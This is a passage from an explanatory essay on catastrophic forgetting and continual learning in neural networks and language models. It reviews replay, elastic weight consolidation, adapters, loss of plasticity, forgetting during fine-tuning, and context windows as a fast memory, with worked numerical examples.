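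## Training methods that protect old knowledge in one network

Researchers developed most methods for training a network without forgetting before 2025, and tested them on networks far smaller than today's language models.

### Replaying old examples

According to *Learning offline* (2021), a review of replay in brains and machines, machine-learning researchers proposed replay long before DeepMind used it in DQN, its Atari-playing program, but the closer parallels with the brain came only with DQN. DQN beat earlier learning programs at 43 of 49 games, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions*, but it learned each game separately. Its replay buffer stabilised learning within a game and did not have to preserve what the program had learned about one game while it learned another.

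The amount of training that replay requires depends on how much old material the network revisits. Suppose a network learns 100 tasks of equal size. If it retrains on everything whenever a task arrives, it does 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tasks' worth of training. If it mixes one old example with each new one, it does about 200. But the old examples take up storage, and by the hundredth task they have to represent 99 earlier tasks. Developers may also have to delete data for privacy reasons.

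A network can instead generate its own training examples for old tasks. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) tested a system with a main network and a generator. When a new task arrives, the generator produces examples resembling the old ones, the main network labels them, and both train on these and the new data.

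The first test presented handwritten digits two at a time: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. In the easier version, the network was told which pair a digit came from and only had to choose between the two. All the methods did well. In the harder version, it had to choose among all ten digits, and only generated replay succeeded. Methods that protected weights failed badly. They gave the network no old examples to compare with the new ones, so it was never trained to tell a 0 from a 2.

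Even when it replayed only one generated example for every 128 new ones, the system beat every method without replay on the harder version. Poor images from a very small generator reduced accuracy only moderately. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that keeping knowledge is much easier than acquiring it. When they reset the main network before each task, so that it had to relearn everything, replaying only a few examples or poor images worked less well.

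But the basic method worked poorly on larger problems. In a sequence of 100 tasks, each with the pixels of the digits shuffled differently, accuracy fell rapidly after about 15 tasks. On photographs of objects, the method did worse than no protection at all, even when the network was given the identity of the task. Van de Ven and colleagues improved it mainly by replaying activity inside the network rather than whole images. Combined with weight protection, the new version reached about 34% accuracy on 100 kinds of object learned ten at a time. This was well above the 1% expected from guessing, but much lower than the accuracy from training on all 100 kinds together.

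In *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (2025), Jun, Marupudi and colleagues built a system closer to CLS theory. It stores compressed codes for a sample of digit images in a modern Hopfield network. When given random noise, the Hopfield network settles on stored codes. A slower network then turns these codes back into images and trains on them. After the system had learned the digits two at a time, a separate classifier correctly identified 89.71% of its reconstructions of test images. The figure was 67.75% without this replay and 95.55% when the slower network trained on all the digits at once.

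These results support the theory's claim that a learner needs a source of old material, but they do not show whether that source must be a separate system. In van de Ven and colleagues' final version, the generator is part of the main network.

### Protecting important weights

A large network can usually perform a task equally well with many different weight settings, some of which may also suit the next task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which keeps the weights close to a setting that works for an old task, A, while the network learns a new one, B. EWC needs no examples of A during training on B.

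The idea came partly from studies of mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months, even as it learns other things. If experimenters erase only those connections, the mouse loses the skill. The neocortex may therefore have its own way of protecting old knowledge, in addition to replay from the hippocampus.

EWC starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a set of weights, θ, in light of the data for both tasks:

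log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The term log p(B | θ) is the negative of the loss, or error, on B. The term log p(θ | A) contains everything the data for A imply about the weights, but it is too complex to calculate exactly. EWC approximates it near θ*_A, the weights at the end of training on A. The loss on A is at a minimum there, so its slope is zero, and the effect of a small change depends on how sharply the loss curves upward. If each weight is treated separately, the approximation is a parabola for each one. Reversing the signs gives the quantity to minimise while training on B:

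L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

- L_B(θ) is the loss on B alone.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after training on A.
- Fᵢ estimates how much A depends on that weight. It is an entry in the Fisher information matrix, which a program can calculate from the same gradients that it uses in training.
- λ sets the importance of A relative to B.

The added term acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

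Suppose training on task A leaves two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, at 1, with F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1. Task B's loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², which is lowest when the weights add up to 4, and λ is 1. Ordinary training on task B raises both weights equally. EWC barely changes θ₁, which is more important to task A, and moves θ₂ instead.

| Training on B | Weights | Sum (target 4) | Estimated rise in loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
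| No protection | (2, 2) | 4 | 5.05 |
| Equal springs of stiffness 5 | (1.29, 1.29) | 2.57 | 0.41 |
| EWC | (1.02, 2.80) | 3.82 | 0.16 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with images of digits whose pixels had been shuffled. Ordinary training destroyed performance on the first task, and restraining every weight equally prevented the network from learning the second properly. EWC allowed it to learn one task after another with only a modest rise in errors. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

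Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained game-playing agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They gave 1 point for human-level play on each game, for a maximum of 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned several games, though their total was lower than separate networks trained on each game would have reached. This was not a test of EWC alone, because the agents also had a replay buffer for each game, a few parameters specific to each game, and a program that identified which game they were playing.

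### Where weight protection fails

EWC can miss a solution because it treats each weight separately. The unit with two weights from the earlier example learned item A, with input (1, 1) and target 1, and ended at (0.5, 0.5). Item B, with input (1, 0) and target 0, then pulls the first weight towards zero. Both weights matter equally to A, so EWC gives them equal springs. If λ is 1, the weights settle at (0.25, 0.5), and the outputs are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Changing λ only shifts the error from one item to the other. The weights (0, 1) would satisfy both items, but the separate springs hold the second weight at 0.5, even though raising it would make up for lowering the first.

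Estimates of importance can also be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues changed a game-playing network's weights only in ways that should have been harmless according to F, but the network still played worse. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) identifies a related flaw in the usual method of calculating F from the errors on old examples. An example that the network already fits well produces a small gradient, so it adds little to F, even though later training can still make the network forget it. In the two-weight unit, the error on A is zero after training, so this method would give A no protection.

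Each new task adds constraints on the network. Van de Ven and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a version of EWC averaged about 70% accuracy over 100 shuffled-digit tasks, and a related method, synaptic intelligence, averaged about 82%. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that using a separate quadratic penalty for each task gives the early tasks too much weight from the third task onward.

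For example, suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and both tasks matter equally. After training on B with a spring pulling it towards 0, the weight settles at 0.5, the right compromise. If the network then learns a third task with one spring at 0 and another at 0.5, the two together pull the weight towards 0.25 instead of 0.5, because they count A twice. Huszár's correction uses a single spring at the latest value and adds up the importance from all earlier tasks. Its storage does not grow with the number of tasks, but a weight that is important for many tasks still becomes hard to move.

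EWC also needs a signal when a task ends, because that is when it records the old weights and calculates their importance. The Atari agents could detect a new game from the screen, but an office assistant that handles invoices, complaints and a change in tax rules in one afternoon gets no such clear signal.

### Adding separate weights

Developers can avoid overwriting a trained network by freezing it and adding an adapter, a small set of new weights. A common type for language models is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer normally multiplies its input, x, by a table of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, U and V:

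output = Wx + UVx

Training changes only U and V. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If V compresses the input to eight numbers and U expands them back to 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

If a firm trains one adapter for invoices and another for expenses, something has to choose between them for each request, and an expense claim with an invoice attached may need both. Adding the adapters together can bring the interference back, because the output for an invoice then includes an extra term, U₂V₂x, from the expenses adapter. This can change a correct answer unless the term is zero for invoices. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this, but then neither benefits from the other's training. Training a single adapter on each task in sequence lets later training overwrite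 what it learned earlier.

Telling a network which task it is doing can make it much more accurate. In the study of 100 shuffled-digit tasks, switching on a different group of units for each task raised the accuracy of synaptic intelligence from about 82% to about 95%. The researchers had to tell the network which shuffle they had used, even during the final test. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that this method cannot work when the network has to identify the task for itself.

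### Loss of plasticity

A network that forgets nothing may still become worse at learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a long series of image tasks. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two of 1,000 kinds of object, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights for the next task, except those of its output connections, which were reset.

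On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and sometimes worse. The tasks had not become harder, so the networks had lost some of their ability to learn.

In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 classes of object, starting with five and adding five at a time. At first it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting was not the cause, because the network kept training on all the earlier images.

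The problem was more serious for a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk with a standard learning method. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot's performance deteriorated after the first change. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every trial.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in networks that had lost plasticity had become "dead", meaning they output zero for every example. Backpropagation doesn't change the weights leading into a dead unit, so the unit may never recover. Other units had become redundant, and the weights had grown. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects growing weights with a fall in the effective learning rate. A change of 0.01 is 10% of a weight of 0.1 but only 0.1% of a weight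 of 10. Raising the effective rate again can restore some of the conditions for learning found early in training.

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new random units. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It updates the weights by ordinary backpropagation.
2. It updates a running score of each hidden unit's usefulness, based on the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
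3. It identifies units old enough to replace and adds a tiny fraction of their number to a running count.
4. When the count exceeds one, it replaces the least useful of these units. The replacement gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it has no immediate effect on the network's answers. The program then protects it from replacement for a set number of steps.

Continual backpropagation replaced about one unit every 200 steps in the 512-unit last hidden layer of the network that learned 100 kinds of object, and the network no longer lost plasticity. The method also worked best on the long series of image pairs, and it kept the robot walking when combined with a slight pull on the weights towards zero.

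The experiments show that ordinary networks can keep learning for a very long time, but not that they remember what they learned. Dohare and colleagues never went back to test the networks on the old image pairs, and in the 100-class test they kept supplying the old images.

### The cure proposed by Sutton and Javed

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the plasticity study, has called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He said this in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab to build AI that keeps learning.

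Sutton and Javed agree with the sceptics about what is wrong with language models. Sutton finds it strange to expect expertise from a system whose weights never change. Javed says that training a model on one new example at a time destroys earlier knowledge. The coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users before each update, but that does not let a single user teach their own copy something specific.

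Their remedy, which involves no artificial hippocampus, would first give every weight its own learning rate and let the system adjust that rate from experience. Most rates would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. This resembles EWC, but it would not need someone to mark the end of each task. They would then add new units, as in continual backpropagation, so the network has room for new knowledge.

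The two-weight unit shows how these parts could work together. Suppose that after it learns A, its original weights have learning rates close to zero. Suppose also that a new random unit computes x₁ − x₂, or zero if that is negative, so it outputs 0 for A and 1 for B. If the new unit's outgoing weight falls from 0 to −0.5, the network's output for B drops from 0.5 to 0, and its output for A stays at 1. The network has then learned B without replay and without forgetting A. This depends on suitable learning rates and on a useful unit appearing by chance, and a large network would need both many times.

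Sutton and Javed had not yet shown that this works at scale. Sutton hoped to combine the two parts within a couple of years. Javed said that developers could not simply apply the algorithms to an existing language model, because a model would have to learn its learning rates while being trained from scratch. He also expected the approach to perform worse than current methods at first, which he thought would deter large AI companies from trying it. If the approach does succeed, it would count against the strong reading of CLS theory.

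### Does the problem persist in larger networks?

Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive, so their results come from much smaller networks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives reasons to doubt that such results carry over to large language models. Developers train these models in several stages on very different data, and the later stages would not work if the models lost most of their knowledge or their ability to learn. Larger models also tend to suffer less interference, and language models already use techniques that help preserve plasticity, such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

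The experiments may also exaggerate the problem by changing tasks suddenly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks stayed plastic far longer when one task blended into the next. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks made later tasks only mildly harder to learn, though the experiment was not designed to simulate long-term use.

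Sudden change cannot be the whole explanation, because the simulated robot collapsed on a floor that never changed. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge also found loss of plasticity in language models trained on a constant mixture of languages (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026). In their main experiment, they trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

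The smallest models, with 5 million and 12 million parameters (excluding embeddings), got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million began to decline only after the seventh cycle, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. The largest, with 314 million, at first improved by more than 1.5%, but it too eventually declined. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that adding parameters can delay the problem but is unlikely to prevent it completely. The largest models in use are far bigger than any they tested, so the decline might begin only after more training than a developer would do.

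## How much language models forget when their weights are updated

The network that lost its addition facts in 1989 had 50 hidden units and started from random weights. A language model has billions of weights and has trained on a wide range of text before anyone teaches it a new fact. Premise 1, that a single network overwrites old knowledge when it learns quickly from a sequence of experiences, might therefore not apply to language models, even if it is true of the older networks.

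The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting has greatly decreased but not disappeared, since language models keep most of their abilities through several very different stages of training. It credits this mainly to model size and to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model trains on huge quantities of text. Pretraining protects larger models more. The essay also suggests that larger models learn more because they forget less. Rare patterns appear only at long intervals in the training text, and a large model is more likely to remember one until it appears again.

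### What size and pretraining change

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million labelled images and then taught them two tasks in turn. The first task was to tell apart airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the second covered dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study, a standard network lost close to 40% on the same kind of sequence, but it lost 20% with EWC and 5% with replay.

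Without pretraining, larger networks forgot about as much as smaller ones. Pretrained networks forgot less even when the researchers stopped their training on the first task early, so that both kinds started with the same accuracy on that task. The likely reason is overlap, as in the two-weight unit. Ramasesh and colleagues found that pretrained networks had less similar internal codes for different kinds of object, and that the similarity fell further as the networks grew. French had to add a training step to separate the codes in a small network.

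In other experiments, larger models forgot less even without pretraining. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that widening a network's layers reduces forgetting by a surprisingly large amount. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested robot-control models trained from scratch. The smallest model scored 0.11 and the largest −0.05 on a measure where a positive score means forgetting.

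Spare capacity may explain part of the advantage. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a modern language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights holds at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then taught both more Spanish while penalising changes in their outputs on text the models had generated. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model was almost full, so any gain in Spanish made its English worse. Among models that had reached the same performance in pretraining, larger ones forgot less.

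Developers often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run. Marek and colleagues cite cases of up to 60,000 tokens per weight. If their result holds for such models, the cheapest models to run could be among the hardest to update. Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting in image networks, but those networks may have had plenty of unused capacity.

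### Forgetting in larger language models

Larger models may also seem to forget less because experimenters train them too little. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean text. They measured forgetting by the rise in each model's average error on English and code, in nats. At the learning rate that had looked best for the new material, the smallest model's error rose by 3.1 nats, which means the typical probability it assigned to the correct next token was divided by 22. The largest model's error rose by 0.1 nats, which means that probability fell by about 10%.

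The largest models had also received far fewer new tokens per weight. When Han and colleagues continued training to 160 million tokens, forgetting grew from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in a model with 6.9 billion weights and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the largest one. They call forgetting at this scale "deferred rather than absent". *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also describes forgetting that grows with the amount of data used in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on narrower material).

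Some studies find that larger models do not reliably forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting of knowledge and reasoning was worse in larger models. In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with 4 billion to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material and found no consistent link between size and forgetting.

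The effects Thede and colleagues found also depended on what they measured. After legal training, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights scored 0.4% higher on a test of general knowledge, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Their definition of forgetting includes changes in behavior, such as answer length, some of which may be harmless. They also used the same training settings for every model, which may have suited some models better than others.

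### Why a model's own outputs are safer training material

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training dozens of versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, using different settings, on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

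Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's output probabilities. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y)·log(p₀(y)/p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives output y, and p(y) is the probability after training. The sum covers all possible outputs and is zero if these probabilities have not changed.

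Suppose a model can answer a question correctly in either of two wordings, A and B. It starts with a probability of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards both wordings equally makes both more likely, and A stays three times as likely as B. Training the model to imitate outside examples that all use B makes both A and the wrong answer less likely.

| Model | Wording A | Wording B | Wrong answer | KL from the original |
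|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| After imitating B | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.19 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but imitation has moved the probabilities much further.

To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network under many conditions. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total change in the weights accounted for 34%. A measure that gave more importance to some weights, much as EWC does, accounted for 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. A developer can calculate the KL divergence without any of the old training data.

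Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would change the small network's outputs least. Training the network on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training it to imitate a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from the answers used in training, not from the reward. The researchers do not know why a large shift on a new task damages older abilities, and they did not test the largest models.

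Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute the idea that a model must train on its own outputs to avoid forgetting. They used ordinary imitation to teach a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to use tools. The settings that scored best on the new task badly damaged the model's older abilities. With a lower learning rate and fewer examples per update, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier performance. The main findings held for a model with 14 billion weights. In another comparison, gently tuned imitation matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

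Imitation did not always do as well. On American bar exam questions, it gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on older abilities, even with settings chosen to balance new learning against forgetting. A method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. It also worked over a wider range of settings, but it too could cause severe forgetting if Joshi and colleagues tuned it only for the new task. Training on a model's own outputs therefore lowers the risk of forgetting, but it is not always necessary and is not enough by itself.

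Joshi and colleagues do not explain why gentler training helps. In the two-weight unit, a lower learning rate only delayed the same result. In their models, the runs that forgot badly did not differ from the others in the overall size of their weight changes. Gentler training may keep the output probabilities closer to the original model's, so the KL explanation could still be right.

Marek and colleagues also found less forgetting at lower learning rates, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of training steps. This is the trade-off between speed and preservation in premise 1. They removed most of this trade-off with replay, which mixed text that the model had generated itself into the new training data. Without replay, a model with 2 million weights learned four kinds of digit problem in turn and completely forgot the earlier ones. It forgot none of them when the researchers sampled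 old problems from a frozen copy of the model and mixed them with the new ones. Replay also nearly eliminated forgetting in a Llama model with 1 billion weights as it learned a language for designing computer chips.

The network supplied the old material itself, as the neocortex does in Singh, Norman and Schapiro's simulation of sleep, so it needed no separate store of past experiences. But random samples from a model are likely to reflect what it produces often, and might rarely include a supplier code that a clerk taught it last week.

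### Twenty facts written one at a time

O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with invented facts comes closer to the clerk's problem. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on twenty facts, one at a time. For each fact, they trained a small adapter and merged it into the model's weights, without returning to earlier facts. After the twentieth, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen. Its answers had to give the exact conclusion, so repeating the fact was not enough.

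The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when each fact had appeared as the same statement in two fixed formats, and 46% when each had appeared in 24 varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the corresponding figures were 3% and 37%.

The researchers also tried distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The teacher was a copy of the current model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student had to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the fact. When the student trained on answers written by the teacher, its accuracy on the earlier facts was 13%. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token, accuracy was 27% or 31%, depending on the version of the KL divergence used. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when trained on their own outputs, but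 direct training on the varied examples worked better.

Varied examples might help because they store a fact more firmly, or because they do less damage to facts already stored. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model, followed by ten others. They tested all four combinations of using repeated statements or varied examples for the original fact and for the ten later ones. They repeated this with 24 different original facts. The table gives the model's accuracy on the original fact after the ten later ones were written.

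| Training for the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples raised accuracy by about 38 points on average when used for the later facts, but made no clear difference when used for the original fact. A firm therefore cannot protect a rule just by teaching it thoroughly, because whether the model remembers it depends mostly on how the firm teaches the next ten rules.

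The model's wrong answers suggest that training on one sentence over and over may teach it to give that sentence in reply to questions on other subjects. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts on which the model failed every question after training on repeated statements. Of 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained something from a fact that the model had learned later.

The size of the updates could also be responsible, because repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did and the experiment did not control for this. The main experiment used a single learning rate, and a lower one might have preserved more. Even with varied examples, the model's score on a 100-question test of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on the twenty facts. Some of the loss may therefore be general damage to the model rather than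 interference between particular facts.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the numbers elsewhere. The models were small by current standards. Most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold, and earlier work on the penguin and the trout suggests that such facts cause the most interference. A firm's ordinary rules might conflict less with what a model already knows. The researchers also work for Baseten, which sells services for running AI models, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though many of their results are discouraging for anyone who wants to sell frequent weight updates.

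### Erased or unreachable knowledge

A model that stops giving a correct answer may have lost the knowledge from its weights, or the knowledge may still be there but the question no longer retrieves it. Hetherington and Seidenberg raised the second possibility when their network relearned old sums faster than it learned new ones. With a language model, researchers can also measure the probability the model assigns to a statement that it no longer gives as an answer.

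O'Neill and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the probability of one standard statement for each fact. They rescaled it so that 0 was the value before the model learned the fact and 1 was the value immediately afterwards. If learning raised the value from −40 to −10, for example, a later value of −19.3 would score 0.69. In the 54 cases where the model had trained on repeated statements and then failed every question about a fact, the median score was 0.69, so most of the original increase remained.

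This is indirect evidence that the facts were still there. It concerns one sentence per fact, and the researchers did not show that anyone could recover the answers.

Other researchers have recovered lost abilities without retraining the model on them. O'Neill and colleagues report that Kotha and colleagues (2024) restored old behaviour by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data. Huashan Sun and colleagues (2025) restored earlier abilities by adding part of the reasoning, or even a meaningless string of text, to the prompt. They call the loss "pseudo forgetting", and Junhao Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the similar term "spurious forgetting". In these cases, fine-tuning seems to have changed which task the model infers from a prompt.

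Knowledge that a model still stores but cannot access can disappear with further training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on an artificial language with known rules, then fine-tuned them on text produced without some of those rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after much longer training.

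*Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can lose access to stored knowledge. Transformers appear to hold much of their factual knowledge in their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, while attention combines information from different tokens. The researchers trained a small transformer to memorise random sequences, then taught it a new way to search a graph, changing only one group of weights at a time.

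The network could still produce about 28% of the memorised information after its feed-forward layers were changed, and 54% after changes to only the attention weights that match queries with keys. Changing the attention weights that determine what content to pass on left only 19%. Those weights are less suited to storing facts than the feed-forward layers, so changing how a network passes information on can cause more forgetting than changing where it stores that information.

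The difference was larger when Peng and colleagues taught a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million weights to work out what computer code does. Training only the query and key weights preserved 67.2% of the model's ability to answer factual questions, while training all the weights preserved 4.6%. The restricted training did at least as well on the new task.

Han and colleagues traced much of the forgetting in their Korean experiment to the output weights for tokens that rarely or never appeared in the new text. At each step, training slightly lowers the probability of every token other than the correct one. For absent tokens, the adjustments are tiny but always in the same direction, and the standard training algorithm enlarges them into full-sized steps. Reducing those steps during training removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven stable tests, without impairing learning. Correcting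 the weights afterwards reversed less than 5% of it, because the same weights had also adjusted to compensate for the drift. Freezing the model's lowest layers, which Han and colleagues attribute to Zheng's paper, made both forgetting and learning worse in this setting.

A rule that the model cannot retrieve is no more useful to its user than one it has lost, unless a different prompt brings it back. The simplest remedy in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment was to restate the fact in the prompt. After the model had been taught twenty facts with varied examples, it answered 77% of the questions that required using them when the prompt included the relevant fact.

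### What remains of premise 1

Developers can now add a broad skill to a large pretrained model with little forgetting if they have enough examples, choose gentle training settings, and test both the old abilities and the new one. Joshi and colleagues used ordinary imitation training to teach a model science questions, then tool use, then law, without catastrophic forgetting at any stage. Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that any new training must overwrite much of what a single network knows.

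The argument that forgetting is a barrier to general AI is stronger when a model must learn a long series of individual facts, particularly facts that contradict its earlier knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues' best method left the model unable to answer more than half the questions after twenty facts, and an office assistant might need to learn that many in a week. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether replay, which mixes earlier facts into each new round of training, would prevent the loss. Replay has worked well elsewhere, but a firm using it would have to keep a record of every fact it wanted the model to retain.

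## Context windows, retrieval and memory tools as a fast memory

A firm that keeps a record of every fact it wants a model to retain could let the model read that record without changing its weights. It can put the record in the context window, search it when a question comes up (retrieval), or have the model keep its own notes with a memory tool. Premise 3 is that language models lack an equivalent of the brain's memory systems, so it matters how much of the hippocampus's work these methods can do. In CLS theory, the hippocampus stores an event after one exposure, keeps similar events apart, recalls a whole event from part of it, influences which memories last, and replays them so that the neocortex can learn.

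### How a model finds things in its context window

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, explain why a memory benefits from storing separate keys and values, as a transformer does in its context window. A key only has to be easy to tell from other keys, while a value has to preserve the content accurately. Similarly, the entries in a book's index lead to the right page but contain none of the explanation. Gershman and colleagues hypothesize that the brain keeps keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the neocortex, and they support this with simulations of known findings about memory.

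Attention keeps similar items apart by exaggerating differences in how well they match the query. As in the modern Hopfield network, an item's share of the output is proportional to e raised to the power of its match score. Suppose two suppliers have similar names, and the key for the right supplier's payment rule scores 5 while the key for the other's scores 4. If shares were proportional to the scores themselves, they would be 56% and 44%, which would blend the two rules. The exponential function makes them 73% and 27%. If training has made the keys more distinct, so that the scores are 5 and 1, the right rule gets 98%.

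An ordinary layer of weights has no such step. Gershman and colleagues review a proof by Irie and others that a linear layer trained in the usual way gives the same output as a memory of all its past corrections:

y = x·W₀ + Σₙ (x·xₙ)·eₙ

Here W₀ is the starting weights, xₙ is a past training input, and eₙ is the error on that input multiplied by the learning rate. For the unit with two weights, the correction for item A contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the output for A. The corrections for item B add up to −0.5, and because B overlaps with A, they reduce A's output to 0.5. Every past correction affects the output in proportion to its overlap with the current input. Attention nearly eliminates the effect of poor matches, which helps explain why a clerk can add many rules to the context window without later rules disrupting earlier ones.

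### The cost of a long context

Keys and values take up far more memory than the text they come from. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number. One token then needs 2 × 1,024 × 2 × 80 = 327,680 bytes, and a million tokens need about 328 gigabytes. The text would fit in about 4 megabytes. If the model had 70 billion weights, they would take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision. Developers can compress the keys and values, but the total still grows with every token they keep. Computation grows faster, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

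Long contexts can also make the right item harder to find. If the right token has a match score of 10 and 1,000 other tokens each score 0, it gets 96% of the attention weight. With a million other tokens it gets 2%, and it would need a score of about 17 to return to 96%. Real models combine many such lookups and can learn sharper matches, so this calculation shows only why length might be a problem.

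*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues as evidence that performance falls as the context grows. Anthropic's software removes old search results and other tool outputs when an agent approaches its token limit, and Anthropic reports that this also improves the model's performance because only relevant material remains.

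Another method leaves a long input outside the window and lets the model search it with a program, read parts of it, and call copies of itself to work on sections. A reader's comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay about learning through notes, reports that models did much better on long inputs this way, even when the whole input would have fitted in the window. With GPT-5, the median cost hardly changed, but each task took several times as long. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and the essay says that models are getting better at using dense information across long contexts.

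### Searching an outside store

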